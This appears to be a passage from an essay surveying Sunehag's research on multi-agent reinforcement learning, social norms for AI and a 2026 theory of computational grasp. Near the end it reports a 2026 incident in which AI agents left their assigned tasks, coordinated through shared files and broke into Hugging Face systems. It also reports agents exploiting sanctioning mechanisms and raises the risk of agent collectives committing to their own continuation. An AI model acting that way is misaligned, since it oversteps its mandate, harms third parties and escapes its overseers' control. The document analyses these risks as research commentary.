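Here $h^i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far, and $a^i$ is its next action. During training, the algorithm adds up the individual values and compares the total with the team's reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. It then adjusts all the networks to reduce the difference. No agent has a reward of its own, and $\tilde Q_i$ need not be the true value of anything. Earlier methods also added up individual values, but learned those values from individual rewards that a designer had to specify.

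After training, each agent can choose its action independently. Changing $a^i$ affects only the $i$-th term, so the sum is largest when each agent maximises its own term. Suppose the first agent's two actions have values 3 and 5, and the second agent's have values 2 and 1. The best total is $5+2=7$, and each agent can find its best action without knowing the other's values. Ten agents with eight actions each need to compute only 80 values, instead of about a billion, one for each combination of actions.

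### The experiments

The experiments used pairs of agents in small two-dimensional mazes. An agent saw only four squares ahead and two to each side. There were three games:

- In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends of a map and must swap ends, so in a narrow corridor one of them has to back out for the other.
- In Fetch, they carry objects back to a drop point, with 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. The best strategy is to alternate, with one agent collecting while the other returns.
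- In Checkers, a wall of lemons blocks the way to some apples. One agent earns the team 10 for an apple and −10 for a lemon, and the other earns 1 and −1. The second agent should clear the lemons and leave the apples to the first.

The seven tasks included three maps each for Switch and Fetch. Sunehag and colleagues compared nine designs, training each ten times on every task for 50,000 episodes. Every design that used value decomposition outperformed both the independent learners and the fully centralised agent. A centralised agent improved greatly when its value was a sum over the two players' actions, but it still did clearly worse than separate networks.

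With the basic version, one agent still became lazy on the Fetch map with one corridor unless the two agents shared network weights. They solved this task perfectly when they shared weights and each was told its role. In Checkers, shared weights hurt performance because one agent's rewards were ten times the size of the other's. Letting the agents exchange information helped there but gave each network more to learn.

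Each agent's learned values also made sense individually. In a recorded game of Fetch, one agent's value rose sharply just before it delivered an object, while its partner's stayed fairly flat, even though the environment had rewarded only the team as a whole. This is good evidence that the method can identify each agent's contribution to the team's reward. But every experiment had just two agents, and Sunehag and colleagues left larger teams, where assigning credit is harder, to future work.

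### What a sum cannot express

The additive assumption fails when the value of one agent's action depends on what the other does at the same moment. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and earn 8 if they choose alike and 0 otherwise. Each agent has one value for A and one for B. The two matching pairs together use each of these four values once, and so do the two mismatched pairs, so both must add up to the same total, when the correct totals are 16 and 0. If the data contain all four pairs equally often, the sum with the smallest squared error is 4 for every pair, so the agents have no reason to prefer any of them.

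In practice this tie is unstable, because agents don't keep sampling evenly. If each chooses A 90 per cent of the time, the best sums are about 7.8 for two As, 1.4 for a mismatch and −5 for two Bs. The last figure is badly wrong, since two Bs also earn 8. But both agents now prefer A, so the team does as well as possible. In a longer task, an agent may also be able to see what its partner has started to do and follow it.

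Penalties cause more lasting problems. Consider a game in which two agents each have three options, and the team earns 8 if both choose the first, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Against a teammate who chooses at random, the first option earns $(8-12-12)/3\approx-5.3$ on average and each of the others earns −4, so both agents learn to avoid the first option and the team earns 0. The first option has the higher average only if the teammate picks it more than 37.5 per cent of the time, and both agents pick it less often as they learn.

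*The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) used one-shot games to measure how well different kinds of network can represent the values that teams need. Tabish Rashid and colleagues had introduced a more flexible alternative, QMIX, in 2018. Sunehag and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of their method. QMIX replaces the sum used in that method with a small neural network that combines the individual values. The network's weights cannot be negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's, and each agent can still act alone by maximising its own value. During training, the weights can also depend on the full state of the environment, which lets an agent's contribution count for more in some situations than in others.

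QMIX cannot represent the matching game exactly either. Under QMIX, if switching from B to A helps the first agent when its partner plays A, the same switch cannot hurt when the partner plays B, but in this game it lowers the payoff by 8. QMIX can still fit the game more closely than a sum can. With even sampling, one of its best fits assigns 8 to two As and about 2.7 to every other pair, which is enough to coordinate the agents. Another fit with the same error assigns about 5.3 to both matching pairs and one of the mismatched pairs, so the agents may still fail to coordinate. Later methods, including QTRAN (2019) and QPLEX (2020), loosen the restriction further and are meant to require only that the agents' individually best actions together form the team's best joint action.

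### Flocks and niches

In 2019 Sunehag worked on groups of agents that had no common reward to divide. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents acquire Flocking and Symbiotic Behaviour in Simulated Ecosystems*, Sunehag, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether simulated animals would learn to coordinate simply because they had to eat and avoid being eaten. Earlier simulations had often rewarded coordination directly or built it into the rules. Their simulation had a food chain of prey, mid-level predators and apex predators. Each animal learned independently and could sense and act only over a limited range.

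Members of a species were interchangeable, and training mixed them in many random combinations across parallel habitats. Their networks could tell species apart but not individuals, and could handle any number of neighbours. Sunehag and colleagues ran the simulation in a three-dimensional physics engine with tens of animals and in a flat grid with up to thousands. Flocking and partnerships between species both emerged. A three-level food chain makes such partnerships possible because an apex predator that hunts mid-level predators also protects their prey. The experiments show that these pressures can be enough to produce flocking, but they are not evidence that real flocks arose this way. *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (2023) cites the work and, as its title indicates, supports a similar conclusion about swarms.

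Ecology also supplied the idea for a later use of value decomposition. According to the principle of competitive exclusion, two species cannot live off the same limited resources for long, because one will drive the other out. Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)*, applied this principle inside a single agent to address the problem of a learner that finds a mediocre source of reward and never looks for a better one. Sunehag's Canberra papers had dealt with the same problem by making the agent optimistic, whereas DTE makes the mediocre source less attractive.

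The agent contains several sub-policies that share most of one network, and one of them controls each episode. If sub-policy $i$ was in control and the return was $R$, training reduces

$$(Q_i-R)^2+\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}Q_j\Big)^2$$

The first term moves the acting sub-policy's estimate towards the return, and the second moves the others' combined estimate towards zero. Suppose the first of two sub-policies makes four in every five visits to a place with a reward of 1. If it is impossible to tell from the observations which one is acting, their estimates settle near 0.8 and 0.2. The second sub-policy would then do better at an unoccupied place with a reward of only 0.75, and it may find a higher reward from there.

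Sunehag and colleagues derived this formula from value decomposition by treating the sub-policies as a team in which every member knows which one earned the reward. Their claim that it is never smaller than the ordinary value-decomposition loss, $(\sum_jQ_j-R)^2$, is incorrect. If the acting sub-policy's estimate is 1 too high and the others' estimates add up to 1, the ordinary loss is 4 and the new one is 2. The ordinary loss is at most twice the new one. The error does not affect the experiments, which test the update itself.

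The first test was a maze with green, blue and red mushrooms worth 0.75, 1 and 1.25 per step. The agent could eat only one mushroom per episode, and the red one was the hardest to reach. With ordinary deep Q-learning, all nine sub-policies settled on blue. With DTE, two settled on green, two on blue and five on red. The networks differed only in the extra term, so this comparison isolates its effect well.

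The other tests used an artificial chemistry, in which an agent carries molecules around a map and earns rewards from particular reactions. In the simpler task, bringing two green molecules together earned a reward of 0.25, and bringing two red ones together earned 0.15. All nine ordinary sub-policies stayed with the red reaction. Under DTE, two switched to green early on, and eventually all nine did. Although DTE is based on exclusion, several sub-policies can share the best niche because the effect weakens once the network can infer from the situation which sub-policy is in control.

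In the hardest task, an agent earned a small reward for holding an orange molecule and a much larger one for keeping two cycles of reactions going and combining their by-products. Combining them also renewed the energy that both cycles needed. An ordinary agent never progressed beyond holding orange molecules. DTE, with either two or nine sub-policies, learned to run the whole system after Sunehag and colleagues gave one sub-policy five times as many training episodes as each of the others.

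Both agents in that task took random actions only 1 per cent of the time, which made it hard to escape a poor strategy by chance. The experiments also didn't compare DTE with methods that give an agent a bonus for exploring, so they don't show which approach is better. DTE as presented assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise pushing an estimate towards zero could make a bad place look better. Sunehag and colleagues contributed the chemistry platform and multi-agent environments built on it to Melting Pot, a suite of tests for groups of agents.

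## Conflicting interests, social norms and Sunehag's present role

Value decomposition needs a reward that the whole team shares, but many groups have no such reward. Fishers on the same lake all want the stock to survive, but each also wants a bigger catch. Researchers call this a mixed-motive setting, because the fishers' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Joel Leibo, a DeepMind colleague who had helped write the value-decomposition paper, specialised in such settings. Alexander Sasha Vezhnevets, also at DeepMind, had worked on agents that split long tasks into sub-goals, and was second author of the paper on Diversity Through Exclusion. Sunehag wrote much of the work described here with one or both of them. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), by Yali Du, Leibo, Sunehag and others, covers both shared-goal teams and mixed-motive groups.

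### Agents that pay one another

One way to get selfish agents to cooperate is to let them reward each other. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), with Sunehag as fourth of six authors, tried this in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. Each agent $i$ has a learned function $r_{\eta^i}$ that looks at what the others do and hands out payments. Agent $j$ then learns from its own reward plus whatever it receives:

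$$r^j_{\text{total}}=r^j_{\text{env}}+\sum_{i\neq j}r_{\eta^i}(o^i,a^{-i})$$

Here $o^i$ is what the agent giving the incentive observes, and $a^{-i}$ is what the other agents do. Giving an incentive carries an immediate penalty and helps the giver only later, if the recipient changes its behaviour. The giver therefore works out how an incentive would alter the recipient's next learning step, and how the changed behaviour would affect the giver's own reward from the environment. It adjusts its incentives to increase that reward, minus the penalty for giving them.

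In the simplest test, one agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door that opens only if another agent pulls a lever. The agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point, so it has no reason to do so unless the other agent gives it more than 1 point in return. Agents that could give each other rewards learned to solve this game. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents clean a river, which earns them nothing, they learned to divide the labour almost optimally. However, the groups were small, and the basic method gives the rewarding agent a model of how the recipients learn, which it would not have when dealing with strangers.

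### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, which Leibo, Vezhnevets, Sunehag and others released in 2021, tests how well agents do with strangers. Researchers had usually tested agents with the partners they trained with, so they could not tell whether an agent was socially capable or had merely adapted to those partners. In Melting Pot, a researcher trains a population of agents in a game, then places some of them among a "background population" of ready-made agents they have never met. Each scenario combines a game with a particular background population. The trained agents may be the majority, with a few visitors from the background population, or they may be the visitors themselves. Their score is their own average reward.

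The 2021 version had more than 80 scenarios, and Melting Pot 2.0, which Sunehag also co-authored, had more than 250 when it was released in 2022. In the first results, agents often did worse with unfamiliar agents than in training. Agents trained to maximise the group's average reward generally did worse than selfish ones, partly because a shared reward again made it hard to tell which agents had earned it. But in Cleanup, only the agents trained on group reward did clearly better than chance.

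Leibo, Vezhnevets and others, without Sunehag, then built Concordia (2023) for agents based on language models. It works like a tabletop role-playing game, in which the agents describe their actions in words and a "game master" decides what happens. A 2024 contest used it to test how well such agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

### Asking what is fitting

The later theoretical work no longer uses reward to explain why people behave as they do. Sunehag is sixth of the fourteen authors on *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen's idea that people act by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do in such a situation? In the paper's model, something like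 a language model answers each question in turn, drawing on memory, and the last answer is the action. Leibo and colleagues call this predictive pattern completion, and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness and not as a literal description of the brain. By contrast, under the axioms Sunehag and Hutter published in 2011, a rational agent maximises expected reward.

The model has to explain why appropriate behaviour depends so much on context, why most of it is automatic, and why its content is often arbitrary. Precedent is a large part of the explanation. Suppose someone could edit a person's memories so that they remembered people always greeting each other with "duck duck duck". If the person then starts using that greeting, it is a convention, something people repeat because others have done it before. A group's convention is more fragile than an individual's because everyone has to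 do their part. If 20 people each do so independently with probability 0.99, all of them do so 82 per cent of the time. At 0.9, the figure is 12 per cent.

Sanctions, which in this theory are any expressions of approval or disapproval, turn conventions into norms. An actor is sensitive to disapproval of an act $a$ if

$$p(a\mid z(o,m'))<p(a\mid z(o,m))$$

where $o$ is the current observation, $m$ is the actor's memory, $m'$ is the same memory with disapproval added after someone did $a$, and $z$ is what the actor brings to mind. The "someone" can be anybody. A person can learn from gossip that an act is frowned upon without ever having done it, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has to receive the penalty itself.

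A norm exists when strangers throughout a society share a pattern of sanctioning, and the pattern is itself a convention. Each reprimand discourages the act and sets a precedent for reprimanding the next offender. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that established norms therefore tend to persist. Nobody can change a norm alone, but a large enough minority can. They cite an experiment by Damon Centola and others in which a minority of about 25 per cent brought a whole group over to its convention. Their evidence comes mainly from existing studies like this one, which fit the theory but were not designed to test it against a theory based on rewards.

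### One model, many communities

The theory implies that AI developers should stop looking for a single set of values to build into their systems. According to Leibo and colleagues, much work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is based on the assumption that some shared objective lies beneath human disagreements. Their clearest example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. They reply that some disagreements would remain however much people thought about them, and that societies hold together anyway because courts, legislatures and norms keep these disagreements under control.

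A phone might have two apps that run on the same language model, one for technical support and one for writing comedy. The model can do either job in either app, but a crude joke is acceptable only in the comedy app, whose users have accepted its norms by opening it. Leibo and colleagues want models to adapt to local norms in this way on a large scale. A company would supply a base model with fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Communities and app developers would make their own copies and teach them local norms, partly through written rules and partly by letting the model learn from how members approve and disapprove of it and of each other. Governments would set standards for the whole system.

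A system that learns from its users can learn bad behaviour from some of them, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when users deliberately taught it to be abusive. The proposed remedy is to check whether a user is a trustworthy guide to the norm, and to keep a newly learned norm inactive until it has passed stress tests.

The same paper has a sceptical passage on catastrophic risk. Leibo and colleagues point out that people disagree about how much to spend even on preventing AI from killing everyone, since the money could go to caring for the sick or preventing concentrations of power. They see the debate as one about present resources, and the priorities of those who worry most about extinction as the values of a particular subculture. This is a reasonable point about politics, but it has no bearing on how likely the danger is, which also matters in deciding what to spend. The passage is the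 joint position of fourteen people, so it is weak evidence of Sunehag's own view.

### Unjust norms

AI systems that learn whatever a community approves of will also learn its injustices. Leibo and colleagues concede that communities can approve of unjust things. Slavery, for example, was once considered appropriate. Doing one's share of office administration looks like a good norm, but research they cite found that such unrewarding tasks fall disproportionately on women. Norms can also stop people from saying things that would reveal how unpopular a dictator is. Leibo and colleagues also accept that norms are often arbitrary, by which they mean only that people could have settled on different ones. An arbitrary norm can still matter a great deal to those who hold it. Russian religious dissenters endured persecution for making the sign of the cross with two fingers instead of three.

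They reply that norms change, and that demands for reform often come from people's sense of who they are. They add that the base model's safeguards and the law limit what any community can teach its copy, and that communities that tolerate harmful discrimination will find it hard to attract members.

The last part is the weakest because, as Leibo and colleagues admit, people with friends in a community may find it too hard to leave. The people a community treats badly may also not be its members. The safeguards are a better answer, but somebody has to choose them, and they apply to everyone. The system therefore still depends on a common set of values, smaller than the one alignment researchers were looking for but just as open to dispute. Leibo and colleagues discuss an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and say there is no single answer to whether the supplier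 should prevent such uses. Their theory explains how a community comes to approve of something but includes no standard by which the community could be wrong.

Sanctioning itself can go wrong among machines. In July 2026, experiments with competing language-model agents showed that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms, although nobody had trained or prompted them to. Mechanisms that estimated each agent's reliability over time, and punished repeated misbehaviour more heavily, resisted this in three simulated environments at comparable or lower cost. Sanctions can therefore work among AI agents, but copying people's informal enforcement won't be enough, and somebody has to design the mechanisms to withstand cheating.

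### Grasp and grind

Sunehag was still at Google DeepMind in October 2026, according to the affiliation on his single-author paper *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026). The paper gives no job title and thanks Leibo in particular for discussions. It returns to the mathematical style of his Canberra years. AIXI chooses the best policy without counting the computation needed to find it, whereas Sunehag makes that computation the centre of his theory.

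Two systems may solve the same problem, one almost at once and the other after an enormous search. The first has a better grasp of the problem, and the second gets there by grind. To make this exact, fix a task, a system's starting state $r$ (including its trained weights and stored files), a limit $\lambda$ on the length of any extra input, and a required performance level $q$. The least work is

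$$w_r^q(\lambda)=\min\{\text{work of a run that reaches } q \text{ with input no longer than } \lambda\}$$

and the system's grasp at a work budget $w$ is the set of levels it can reach:

$$\mathcal G_r(\lambda,w)=\{q: w_r^q(\lambda)\le w\}$$

One system has a better grasp than another if it needs no more work to reach any level of performance the other can reach, and less work to reach at least one of them. Often neither system meets this condition. For example, one chess program may play better with little computation, while another plays better with a lot.

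The limit on input matters because a hint reduces the work a program has to do. Suppose a program has to find a string of 20 binary digits by testing candidates in order, and the answer is all ones. With no hint, it makes $2^{20}$, or about a million, tests. Each correct digit supplied in advance halves the search, so ten digits leave 1,024 tests. If only one system received the hint, a comparison would be a poor measure of the systems themselves.

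Stored knowledge can save far more computation than hints. In another example, each cell in a row holds 0 or 1, and at every step each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, the values of the cells in between cancel, so the answer is the cell's starting value plus that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A program that stores this rule only has to read along the row and do one addition. Discovering the rule is a separate task that takes work of its own, which Sunehag calls acquisition depth. Training a language model likewise takes work in advance that saves computation later.

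For systems that answer partly at random, the paper compares the work needed to reach a given reliability. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten needs 22 independent attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds on two in five needs five attempts. A test that recorded only whether each model eventually solved the problem would not show this difference.

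A machine may also solve a problem without improving people's understanding of it. In September 2026, roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Sunehag argues that such a proof improves human understanding only if it gives mathematicians ideas that reduce their work on related problems, and that the size of the computation does not show whether it does. A paper posted the next day built a further result on the proof, which is some early evidence that it provided such ideas.

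The same measure gives a strict test for recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will build ever better successors. Each successor must be better and also able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same resources. If an improvement of a fixed size takes 100 steps at first, the number of steps can fall at most 99 times, so a longer chain of successors must make larger improvements or use different inputs. Progress can speed up without meeting this test. If human effort is the bottleneck and machines take over some of it, each advance may arrive sooner even though it takes more total work.

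Sunehag acknowledges using many language models to draft text and to develop and check proofs, and takes full responsibility for the content. The definitions make comparisons precise, but the least work needed for a realistic task is rarely known, and a successful run gives only an upper bound. The usual substitute measures, tokens and money, depend on how a system is built.

### Who should organise the agents

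The paper also contains the clearest statement of Sunehag's views on AI risk. It arrives at them by considering how much extra work organisation takes. Suppose two components each receive one binary digit and have to report whether the digits differ. A single process with access to both digits needs five operations. Two separate components need 13 if one always sends and the other always reports, and 18 if they have no fixed roles and both do everything. Established roles save work, but splitting the job still takes more operations than doing it in one place.

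Assigning roles can be harder than doing the work itself. If ten workers each suit exactly one of ten roles, and only trials can reveal which, finding the full assignment may take 45 trials. Once the roles are assigned, any request takes one action. Sunehag suggests that the need to assign roles may help explain why biological and social systems grow more elaborate than their basic tasks require. It also creates a risk that a collective of AI agents will develop shared commitments that no user gave it, including a commitment to keep itself going.

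The main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents in separate runs had used shared files as message boards, and those that read the notes left their assigned tasks to join collective projects. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but that this very rarely limited what they did. Sunehag suggests that a system with low grasp may have moral knowledge but fail to apply it in the work it puts into a task. He notes that competing objectives could also explain the behaviour. The second explanation seems to fit better, since the agents recognised the problem and carried on.

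The incident is a problem for the 2024 theory. Leibo and colleagues had argued that fears of AI systems indifferent to side effects belonged to a time when researchers expected powerful AI to come from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating human language. They wrote that a modern model understands common-sense constraints and can be told to behave as a human janitor would. By 2026 developers were using both methods, and agents that understood the constraints broke them anyway. However, the 2024 paper had warned that norms among machines could drift away from human values if people had no way to sanction them.

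Sunehag concludes that developers should train agents to leave authority over agreements, commitments and project priorities with their human users. An agent could still do extensive work and direct other agents within an approved mandate, but it would refer anything beyond that mandate to its user. The same would apply to household robots, so that requests passed from device to device, or intentions guessed from a bystander's gaze, could not gradually redirect them. He also concludes that people should not let an emerging society of agents take charge of social coordination, because it could spend more and more of its work on sustaining itself and pursuing its own goals.

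The mathematics supports only part of this. It shows that independent agents may waste work on finding partners and negotiating roles, but a human-directed system needs supervision and checking, and Sunehag accepts that either could take more work. The case for human authority therefore rests on the danger that agents' goals will drift, for which there is so far little evidence beyond incidents like the one in July. It also conflicts with Leibo and colleagues' earlier theory, in which a group's norms determine how a personal assistant should treat other people, whatever its owner has programmed. Leaving authority with the user protects against agents that set their own priorities, but it does not help when the user wants to break the norm.
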